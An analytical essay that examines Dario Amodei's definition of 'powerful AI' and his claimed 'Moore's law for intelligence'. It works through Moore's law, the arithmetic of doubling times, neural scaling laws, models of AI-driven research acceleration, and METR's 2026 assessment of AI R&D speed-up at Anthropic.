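# "Powerful AI" and the claim of a Moore's law for intelligence

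## What "powerful AI" and "Moore's law" mean

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" as, roughly, a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for weeks and runs in millions of copies. He expects such systems within a few years, because AI has been improving along a steady trend that he compares to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "only a year or two longer" of the trend would probably be enough to reach that level. People dispute both the level and the trend that should reach it.

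The systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Amodei expects powerful AI to be similar, though he says it might have a different design or consist of several models working together.

### The six properties

Amodei defines "powerful AI" with a list in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do.

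Amodei's first criterion is intelligence. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving theorems that nobody has proved, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, so "Nobel Prize winner" is a figure of speech for the best human experts. A system could be mediocre in a few fields and still qualify, since the criterion covers only "most" of them.

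The system also needs every channel open to a remote worker: text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, make videos, and give people instructions or take instructions from them. Amodei wants the system to do all of this with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. That is considerably harder than outdoing Nobel laureates in most sciences, because the system must also outdo the best film-makers and laboratory directors.

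Amodei's "powerful AI" is also autonomous. It can be given a task that takes hours, days or weeks and do it as a smart employee would, asking questions when necessary. Amodei does not specify whether these times refer to the machine's running time or the time a person would need, and the difference is large for a fast machine. At ten times human speed, one week of running time covers ten weeks of human work. At a hundred times, it covers nearly two years. He also gives no success rate, though completing only half of week-long assignments successfully would be unacceptable for an employee at most firms.

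Powerful AI has no body. It can operate existing computer-controlled robots, tools and laboratory equipment, and in theory it could design new ones for its own use. The test therefore excludes physical work such as plumbing, unless someone has built a robot that can do it.

The next property is the number of copies of a model that can run and their speed, which both depend on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Training a large model takes so much compute that the same chips can afterwards run a huge number of copies. Amodei estimates millions, based on the size of the computer clusters he expected around 2027, with each copy reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By his estimate, the models of 2024 already worked at this speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20. Bigger models run more slowly and better chips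 run faster, and he thought the two effects had so far cancelled out. A million copies at ten times human speed would read and write as much as ten million people, although slow software and the physical world may limit them.

Lastly, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs. Amodei summarizes the whole list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

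Some of these properties leave much more room for disagreement than others. The number of copies and their speed depend on chips, and engineers can count and time them. Access to a keyboard or a laboratory robot depends on connecting the AI to it. Skill and independence are much harder to assess, and most of the disagreement over whether powerful AI is near is about them.

In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, changing only the punctuation. Keeping it fixed is to his credit, because it makes his forecast easier to check. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or could take much longer. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out, and in June he again spoke of a year or two. His earliest date has thus moved from 2026 to 2027. He had offered 2026 as the earliest date,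 not the likely one, so this is not a failed prediction.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, was less careful in its 2025 recommendations to the White House. It said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited his essay for this. It also shortened his definition to four properties, leaving out the millions of copies and the speed. It required systems "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners, while Amodei required them to be smarter. A system could therefore meet the company's definition but not Amodei's.

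Both versions describe what AI can do rather than its effects on the world. Amodei expects large changes in medicine and the economy to follow over the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He rejects the idea that such a system would transform everything within days, because cells grow at their own pace, physicists lack data that only a bigger particle accelerator could supply, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and clinical trials have to follow the law. Changes in hospitals or national income would therefore be poor indicators of whether powerful AI had arrived, at least for the first few years.

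### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

An older name for something like this is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the term to 1997, when it served to distinguish the idea from "expert systems", the rule-following programs that then dominated AI research. Amodei dislikes the term because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has picked up too much hype and "sci-fi baggage". Besides "powerful AI", he suggests "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which is clumsier but describes what he means more clearly.

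The complaint about imprecision seems fair. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, hosts a document that reserves "AGI" for systems that can take over nearly all non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. This requires less skill than Dario Amodei's definition but longer projects, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told an interviewer in January 2026 that by some definitions AI had already surpassed AGI, with coding as her clearest example, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). A few months later, Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) reported sceptics who think AGI may be decades or even centuries away. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but a fair amount must come from differing definitions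 of AGI.

"Powerful AI" is better because it gives people particular things to look for, but it is still a description rather than a test. Nobody has set a standard for "extremely good novels", and "smarter" could mean many things. In a footnote, Amodei defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems across many domains, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether this is a single ability. Some believe that a general factor, known as *g*, underlies the various mental skills, while others see only a collection of separate abilities. He leaves that debate for another time.

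He can probably do so for the definition alone, since one can compare a machine with people field by field without adding up the results. But intelligence can grow at a certain rate only if it is a quantity, and some critics deny that it is.

### What Moore counted

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) for the magazine *Electronics*. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, mainly transistors, the tiny switches that engineers use to build computers.

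Moore was writing about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to be faulty, and past a certain point the waste outweighs the saving. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had been roughly doubling each year, saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

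According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had drawn a line through only five points, covering the years 1959 to 1964. Half a century later he called the result "a wild extrapolation", but it turned out to be about right. Moore reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that the complexity of chips had approximately doubled every year since their introduction. Sixteen doublings, from the single transistor of 1959 to the largest memory chip of 1975, are an increase of about 65,000 times.

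Moore then split the growth into three factors. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed the components about 32 times more densely. Those two factors multiply to 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer, but he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because the newest designs left little surface to save. So he predicted that by the end of the decade the doubling would take about two years instead of one.

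Three trends, each with its own cause and limit, multiplied together to produce what had looked like one smooth trend. Moore foresaw a bend in it because he knew about these three trends, and he could not have predicted it from the chart alone.

People now call the slower rate Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* gives it as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years with minimal rise in cost. (The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from an Intel executive, David House, who was estimating chip performance, not the number of transistors.) Mollick (2006) contrasts the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" for companies with the fact that Moore halved the rate after ten years. Transistor counts still rose more than ten-million-fold in under fifty years, before growth began to fall behind the two-year schedule around 2010.

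Chip makers used Moore's law, which is not a law of nature, to plan years ahead and set research targets, and each firm had reason to expect its rivals to keep to the schedule. Some observers have therefore called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Keeping to the schedule also took a growing research effort, which bears on whether AI can advance at a similarly steady pace.

The most important feature of Moore's law for the comparison with AI is that it counts transistors, which are physical objects that anyone with the right microscope can count. The count has a true zero, so a chip with 2,000 transistors has exactly twice as many as a chip with 1,000. Many scales have no true zero, and "doubling" has no fixed meaning on them. For example, zero is a convention in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, since the same two days are at 68 and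 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

### Doubling times and the shapes of curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. The rate is easiest to express as a doubling time. A quantity that starts at *N* and doubles every *d* years reaches *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years.

Small differences in *d* have large effects over time. For about half a century, the number of calculations a computer could perform per unit of energy doubled roughly every year and a half. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about two and a half years. Over a decade, the older rate gives a hundredfold gain and the newer one a sixteenfold gain.

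On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve stays near zero and then rises steeply, which makes the early years hard to read. Analysts usually plot it on a logarithmic axis instead, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Every doubling then moves the line up by the same amount, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line, and a shorter doubling time gives a steeper one. Moore's 1975 revision halved the slope of his line from that point on.

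The same arithmetic can turn a trend into a date. If some measure of AI stands at 1 today and the target is 1,000, the target is about ten doublings away, or a little over three years if each doubling takes four months. If the target should have been 8,000, that adds only three doublings, or one more year. A mistake about the doubling time matters more. At eight months per doubling, even the original target is nearly seven years away. This partly explains why a forecaster who trusts an exponential can accept a loose definition of the goal. The reasoning works only if the goal can be placed on the scale and the exponential continues.

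It is hard to tell from the early part of a curve whether growth will stay exponential. Many things, such as bacteria in a dish, grow along an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off as it nears a limit. Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The invented numbers below illustrate all three patterns.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | Faster than exponential |
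|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 21 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 | 895 |

The exponential doubles every year. The S-curve starts at almost the same rate but slows as it nears its ceiling. In the last column, the yearly multiplier itself rises, from 2 in the first year to 2.1 in the second and 2.7 in the eighth. Up to year three, both of the other curves stay within about 15 percent of the exponential, so anyone whose measurements were off by 20 percent could not tell which curve they were on, but by year eight the difference would be obvious.

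The higher an S-curve's limit, the longer it resembles an exponential. With a limit of 10,000 instead of 100, the S-curve would reach about 250 in year eight, against 256 for the exponential. On a logarithmic axis, the S-curve eventually bends down and the faster-than-exponential curve bends up, but an analyst can't use the chart to tell the curves apart until the bend appears.

How well Moore's law carries over to AI depends on what one measures. Compute is a count of calculations, so like a transistor count it has a true zero and can double any number of times. Researchers mostly measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models, and they usually give the score as a percentage of tasks solved. That score must level off as it nears 100, even if the models' underlying ability keeps growing, and a model that already scores 60 percent cannot double its score.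 Finding a Moore's law in what AI can do therefore requires a measure with no upper limit.

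## The case that AI capability grows at a steady exponential rate

Amodei compared AI progress to Moore's law in three interviews in January 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "we basically have a Moore's law for intelligence" (transcript by Chiang, *Read With Me*). He said that every three to six months the press swings between thinking AI will change everything and thinking it is a bubble, while the models improve along a "smooth exponential line". Later that month, he told NBC News that it feels as if there is now "almost a Moore's law for intelligence" (Stellar Moments, *Dario Amodei on AI's Adolescence*, 2026).

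Amodei gave his most specific estimate in an interview with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, which Bloomberg covered in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that cognitive ability doubles every 4 to 12 months "depending on the metric", but does not name the metrics. This range is very wide. Over three years, doubling every 12 months gives 8-fold growth, while doubling every 4 months gives 512-fold growth.

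Amodei also told Bloomberg that an exponential seems slow for a long time and then "just zooms past you" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*). This can happen at a constant growth rate. Suppose AI capability is an eighth of some human standard and doubles every four months. It reaches the standard after a year and eight times the standard a year later. People who compare AI only with themselves would see little of interest for years and then be overtaken quickly.

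The comparison with Moore's law is older than these interviews. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computing had grown exponentially since before the chip existed, because a new technology took over whenever an old one reached its limits, and that the growth rate itself was rising. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested on Twitter that a new Moore's law might soon start, with the amount of intelligence in the universe doubling every 18 months. Running twice as many copies of the same model would arguably double that amount, so Amodei's claim, which is about how capable the models are, is stronger.

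### The argument in four steps

Amodei gives his reasons briefly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says that the timing of powerful AI deserves an essay of its own. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. As developers add compute and training tasks, AI gets predictably better at essentially every mental skill that anyone can measure.
2. This has been going on for about a decade.
3. The gains are similar across coding, mathematics, biology, finance, physics and other fields.
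4. If the trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

Amodei writes that continued exponential growth "is not certain", and adds in a footnote that his confidence has grown over time but some doubt remains. He concludes that powerful AI is near only if the trend continues, so a critic could accept the whole argument and still think powerful AI is far away. He also thinks progress will probably be faster than a steady exponential, because AI now helps build its successors.

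Nobody has given the same test to the models of 2016 and those of 2026, so the decade-long record in step 2 is less consistent than it sounds. Amodei often compares progress to moving up through school. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that models had gone from a smart high school student to a smart college student and then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work, with coding further ahead. This describes the direction of progress well, but it cannot establish a constant doubling time, because nobody knows whether the step from high school to college is as large as the step from college to a doctorate.

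His starting point also seems too low. He writes that AI could barely produce a single line of code three years before January 2026, but in 2022 programmers were already paying for GitHub Copilot, which could complete whole functions. AI has still improved enormously at coding since then, but starting from almost nothing makes the progress look steeper.

Step 3 matters because "essentially everything" includes the fields where AI improves most slowly. Suppose AI needs six more doublings to pass people in each of two fields. If ability doubles every 4 months in one field and every 12 months in the other, the two ends of Amodei's own range, AI passes people in two years in the first and six in the second. Amodei acknowledges that AI's strengths differ from people's, but says that AI is advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension" and that the unevenness may therefore not matter in the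 end.

He is less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is optimistic because of what he saw at OpenAI when it moved from GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of fiction, to GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web. GPT-2 could do things nobody had set out to teach it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of the statistical method called linear regression. He expects the same breadth to emerge as developers move from training on contest mathematics to many kinds of task, and says that skills are already spreading from checkable tasks to tasks that are harder to check.

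### The scaling law

Step 1 has the best evidence. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, data or compute. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Amodei, then at OpenAI, guided the project, and he, Kaplan and McCandlish later helped found Anthropic.

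A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on a token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.30, 50 percent gives 0.69, and 100 percent gives zero. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model was not trained on.

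Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on up to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The shape of a model, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference. Its size, the amount of data and the compute made a large one. When the researchers divided compute between size and data in the best way they could find, the loss followed this formula:

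*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C* is the compute used in training and *C*₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days. (One petaflop-day is a million billion calculations per second, kept up for a day.) Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of about 3.4 percent. Multiplying the compute by ten cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

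| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss given by the formula | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

The last column converts the loss into a number of equally likely options. A model with a loss of 2.66 is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among 14 such options. Each row uses ten times as much compute as the row above it, but each tenfold increase lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before, so Kaplan and colleagues wrote of "diminishing returns".

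Exponential growth in compute turns these diminishing returns into steady progress. If compute doubles every six months, the loss falls by 3.4 percent every six months, or 6.7 percent a year, for as long as the law holds. At that rate the loss halves every ten years, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Amodei is therefore right that a steady increase in inputs produces a smooth trend, but this trend is far slower than a doubling every 4 to 12 months.

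Later work has mostly confirmed the formula within the range tested. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies that fit this kind of curve get an exponent of about 0.05. The paper also describes how OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Predicting a result before running the experiment is much better evidence than fitting a line to past results.

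The law cannot hold forever, because text is not fully predictable. No model could always know the next word of a novel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account, therefore adds a floor to the formula:

*L* = *L*_floor + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Extra compute shrinks only the second term. The exponent α can also vary between settings, and the textbook treats the law as a local fit to data, not a universal theorem.

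Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their law would break down. Their recipe put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. At around 10,000 petaflop-days, their formula for compute would predict a lower loss than was possible under their separate formula for data, given so little text. The two formulas would then conflict, so the researchers expected the law to fail at or before that point, though their estimate of the point was uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.

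Developers then changed how they balanced model size and training data. In 2022, DeepMind's study of a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase data about as fast as model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much extra compute the older approach would need to match the newer one. A better method can thus substitute for more compute and help sustain a trend that would otherwise have slowed.

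### From prediction error to ability

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power", and linked to the paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The paper gives a formula for a model's error, or loss, and does not contain that prediction. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to investigate whether a lower loss led to better results on useful language tasks.

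Taken literally, the sentence also means that every extra unit of compute multiplies ability by the same factor, which would be extremely fast growth. Amodei presumably means that ability grows exponentially over time, as compute does. Even this requires ability to rise very steeply as the loss falls. If compute and ability both double every six months, ability has to double each time the loss drops by 3.4 percent.

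A small drop in a model's loss may represent a large improvement. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance between a model's loss and the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, might be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself. If the floor is 1.7 and a model improves from 2.0 to 1.85, its loss falls by only 7.5 percent, but its distance from the floor halves. The remaining error may also be the most valuable to eliminate. In a mathematical proof, for example, most tokens are easy to guess, and the few that carry the key idea barely affect the average loss.

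Small improvements in reliability can also double the length of the tasks a model can finish. If a task has many steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has an even chance of finishing about 138. Each halving of the failure rate doubles the length. Real tasks are less regular, because models can notice and repair mistakes and some steps are much harder than others. The scaling law also describes loss rather than the failure rate per step, so we can't use it to predict how quickly the failure rate falls. Still, task length has a true zero and no ceiling, and METR uses a measure of this kind.

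Researchers have tried to measure the link between loss and ability directly, with mixed results. According to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Owen (2024) found that scores on two broad sets of test questions follow an S-curve as models scale up and are fairly predictable. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

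*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, lists several exceptions to steady improvement: tasks on which models show no progress and then suddenly improve, tasks on which larger models do worse, and tasks on which performance first falls and then recovers. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make gradual improvement look sudden. Careful scoring removes some of this irregularity, but the review concludes that some remains.

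Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even when researchers change the model's size or design. If the data changes, two models with equal losses can have different skills. For example, a model trained on a lot of chemistry text should be better at chemistry than one trained on very little, even if both predict text equally well overall. This complicates long-run forecasts because developers often change their data.

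*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes the usual way of predicting test scores, which uses an S-curve to convert a model's average loss into a score. It proposes a trained predictor that instead uses the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier test scores. This may well forecast scores better. But if researchers need all this information to predict a test result, the average loss alone is a poor guide to when powerful AI might arrive.

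Many recent gains also come from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. Patel pointed out to Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for this stage. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same pattern there, and that other companies have published examples in which scores on mathematics contests are "log-linear" in the amount of training. This means that if ten times the training adds 10 points, a hundred times adds 20. Exponential growth in training would therefore raise the score linearly, and only until it approached 100 percent. This is good evidence that more training keeps helping, but it supports exponential growth in ability only if each additional point represents a larger gain than the last.

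The scaling law is good evidence that models will improve as compute grows, but much weaker evidence for any particular doubling time. Amodei's figure of 4 to 12 months has to come from direct measurements of what models can do.

### Reasons to trust the trend

It can be reasonable to extrapolate a trend without a full theory behind it. Moore did so from five data points and was about right for ten years. Amodei's forecast also extends a fairly long record by a fairly short time. By a rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, something that has lasted ten years has a 10 in 12 chance, or about 83 percent, of lasting at least two more, assuming there is nothing special about the present moment. That assumption may be false, for example if money or data is about to run short, but someone who expects the trend to end this year in particular should have a reason.

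Amodei says that every few months the public becomes convinced that AI is "hitting a wall", but that capabilities have kept rising. He doesn't list these predictions, so it is hard to know how many there were or how serious they were. According to The Decoder, his sister Daniela quoted a saying among her colleagues at the company, "The exponential continues until it doesn't", and said that the team there had believed every year that the pace could not keep up, but every year it did.

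Failed predictions that AI progress would hit a wall count against the people who made them, and they are some evidence that the trend is robust. They are not evidence that there is no wall, because an S-curve would produce the same false alarms until it began to flatten.

A better reason for confidence is that the trend does not depend on a single technique. Amodei told Patel that he has held the same view since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever methods matter little compared with seven factors, including the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement at any scale. On this view, pre-training on text and reinforcement learning are two ways of using the same ingredients, so when one yields less, developers can put more into the other.

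A smooth trend could emerge from uneven steps. One company may release a disappointing model and another may find a better training method, but neither event has much effect on the average over several years. Moore's law was similar in that larger chips, finer circuit lines and cleverer designs all contributed to one curve.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, makes the same comparison more critically in his notes on Amodei's essay. He describes scaling laws as jagged up close and smooth from a distance, and calls this a reinterpretation like those that kept Moore's law alive. He has a point, because the claim that AI keeps getting more capable, by whatever method, is much harder to refute than the 2020 law, which was a precise formula about loss and compute. A test of the trend should use one measure, chosen in advance, even after developers have found a new way to improve something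 else.

Amodei's forecasts have been decent but not precise. He told Patel that the exponential had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", although he had not foreseen that coding in particular would advance so quickly. An error of that size is small over a decade, but it is as large as the "year or two" that he now thinks may remain.

### Amodei's interest in the answer

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI. He told Patel that its revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, when it reached $9–10 billion. Investors will pay more for such a company if they believe powerful AI is close, so it is natural to suspect him of hype.

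Amodei's recent behaviour does not settle the matter. In September 2026 he called the exponential a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and on making the model behave as intended (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). A salesman would not normally hold back his product, but the company's shares rose on the news, so the delay may have cost its owners nothing (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

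It is probably not worth trying to work out what he really believes. His financial interest is a reason to check his evidence, and some of it is easy to check. Researchers with no stake in Anthropic have refitted the scaling laws and found similar exponents, and outside groups run their own tests of what models can do. Other evidence rests largely on his word, such as his reports of reinforcement learning results inside Anthropic and his impression of the models due in the next few months. That evidence deserves less weight, but inferring doubling ability from falling error would be just as large a leap if someone with no financial interest had made the argument.

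## The case that progress will speed up as AI does AI research

A forecast of steady exponential progress may be too low, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. If each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner, the doubling time will shrink and progress will be faster than exponential.

Amodei has moved towards this view. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine". He argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when something else, such as a slow experiment, holds up the work. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research substantially and might be only one to two years from building the next generation on its own. When he called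 for the industry to slow down in September, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building its successors, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

He could hold both views at once, but they affect his forecast differently. The footnote was about AI that already meets his definition, and a feedback loop can make that AI arrive sooner only if it starts before the AI exists.

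### How the loop works

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, turned the idea into a simple model. They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research and that the number of chips then stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. Software here means everything except the chips: model design, training methods, data and the tools that models use. Fixing the chips makes this a harder test of Good's idea, because sceptics often argue that better chips take too long to develop and manufacture for AI progress to run away.

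Better software lets each AI researcher run on less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. More researchers find improvements faster, and those improvements let the chips run even more researchers. But improvements also get harder to find, since researchers make the easy ones first. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with invented numbers. At the start, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. The chips can then run two researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the slowing scenario, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating scenario.

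| Doubling | AI researchers | Slowing: papers needed | Slowing: months | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both scenarios. When the number of papers needed triples but the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last. When the number of papers needed grows by half, each doubling takes 25 percent less time than the last. The months in the last column never add up to more than eight, however many rows one adds, so the model predicts infinite progress within eight months. In reality, the software would reach some physical limit first. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

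The balance between the two effects comes down to one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double the software once, researchers have to multiply that total by 2^(1/*r*). The number of AI researchers doubles as well, so each doubling of the software takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. This factor is above 1 when *r* is below 1, and below 1 when *r* is above 1. In the table, *r* is about 0.63 in the slowing scenario and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

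Progress can be fast for a while even when *r* is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software is 32 times better after ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems in early 2025, though that improvement also came from more and better chips. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the software is 32 times better in under eleven weeks.

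Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field, and got 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for improvements that multiply one another and for new abilities, which efficiency figures miss. They then lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made this progress while their supply of compute was growing.

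The final range is centred on 1 in ratio terms, so it barely favours either outcome. Both adjustments are rough judgements, and either is large enough to change the answer. Eth and Davidson called runaway growth "at least decently likely", which is about the strongest claim the range can support. They also point out that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. If AI takes over the research early, while plenty of easy improvements remain, *r* is more likely to be above 1 at that point.

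The model starts from full automation, which nobody has reached. Until then, the tasks people still have to do limit the gain. If those tasks take up a quarter of a researcher's time, even infinitely fast AI can make the researcher at most four times as productive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, there was little good evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, noted that coding is only part of research. He calculated that AI coding tools had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was worth as much as before, which is a big assumption when AI writes the lines. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Surveys were also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized one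 by Anthropic for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an Anthropic model released that spring, called the evidence "extremely limited".

Anthropic then let METR investigate inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. These records covered unreleased models, though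 METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

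The index has an arbitrary zero, like a temperature scale, but one can still compare how fast scores rise if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. That assumption is the weakest part of the estimate. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval does not include this uncertainty.

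When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The unreleased models, however, strengthened the case for a lasting change. With only the public models, one could attribute the whole rise to a single jump at Mythos, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

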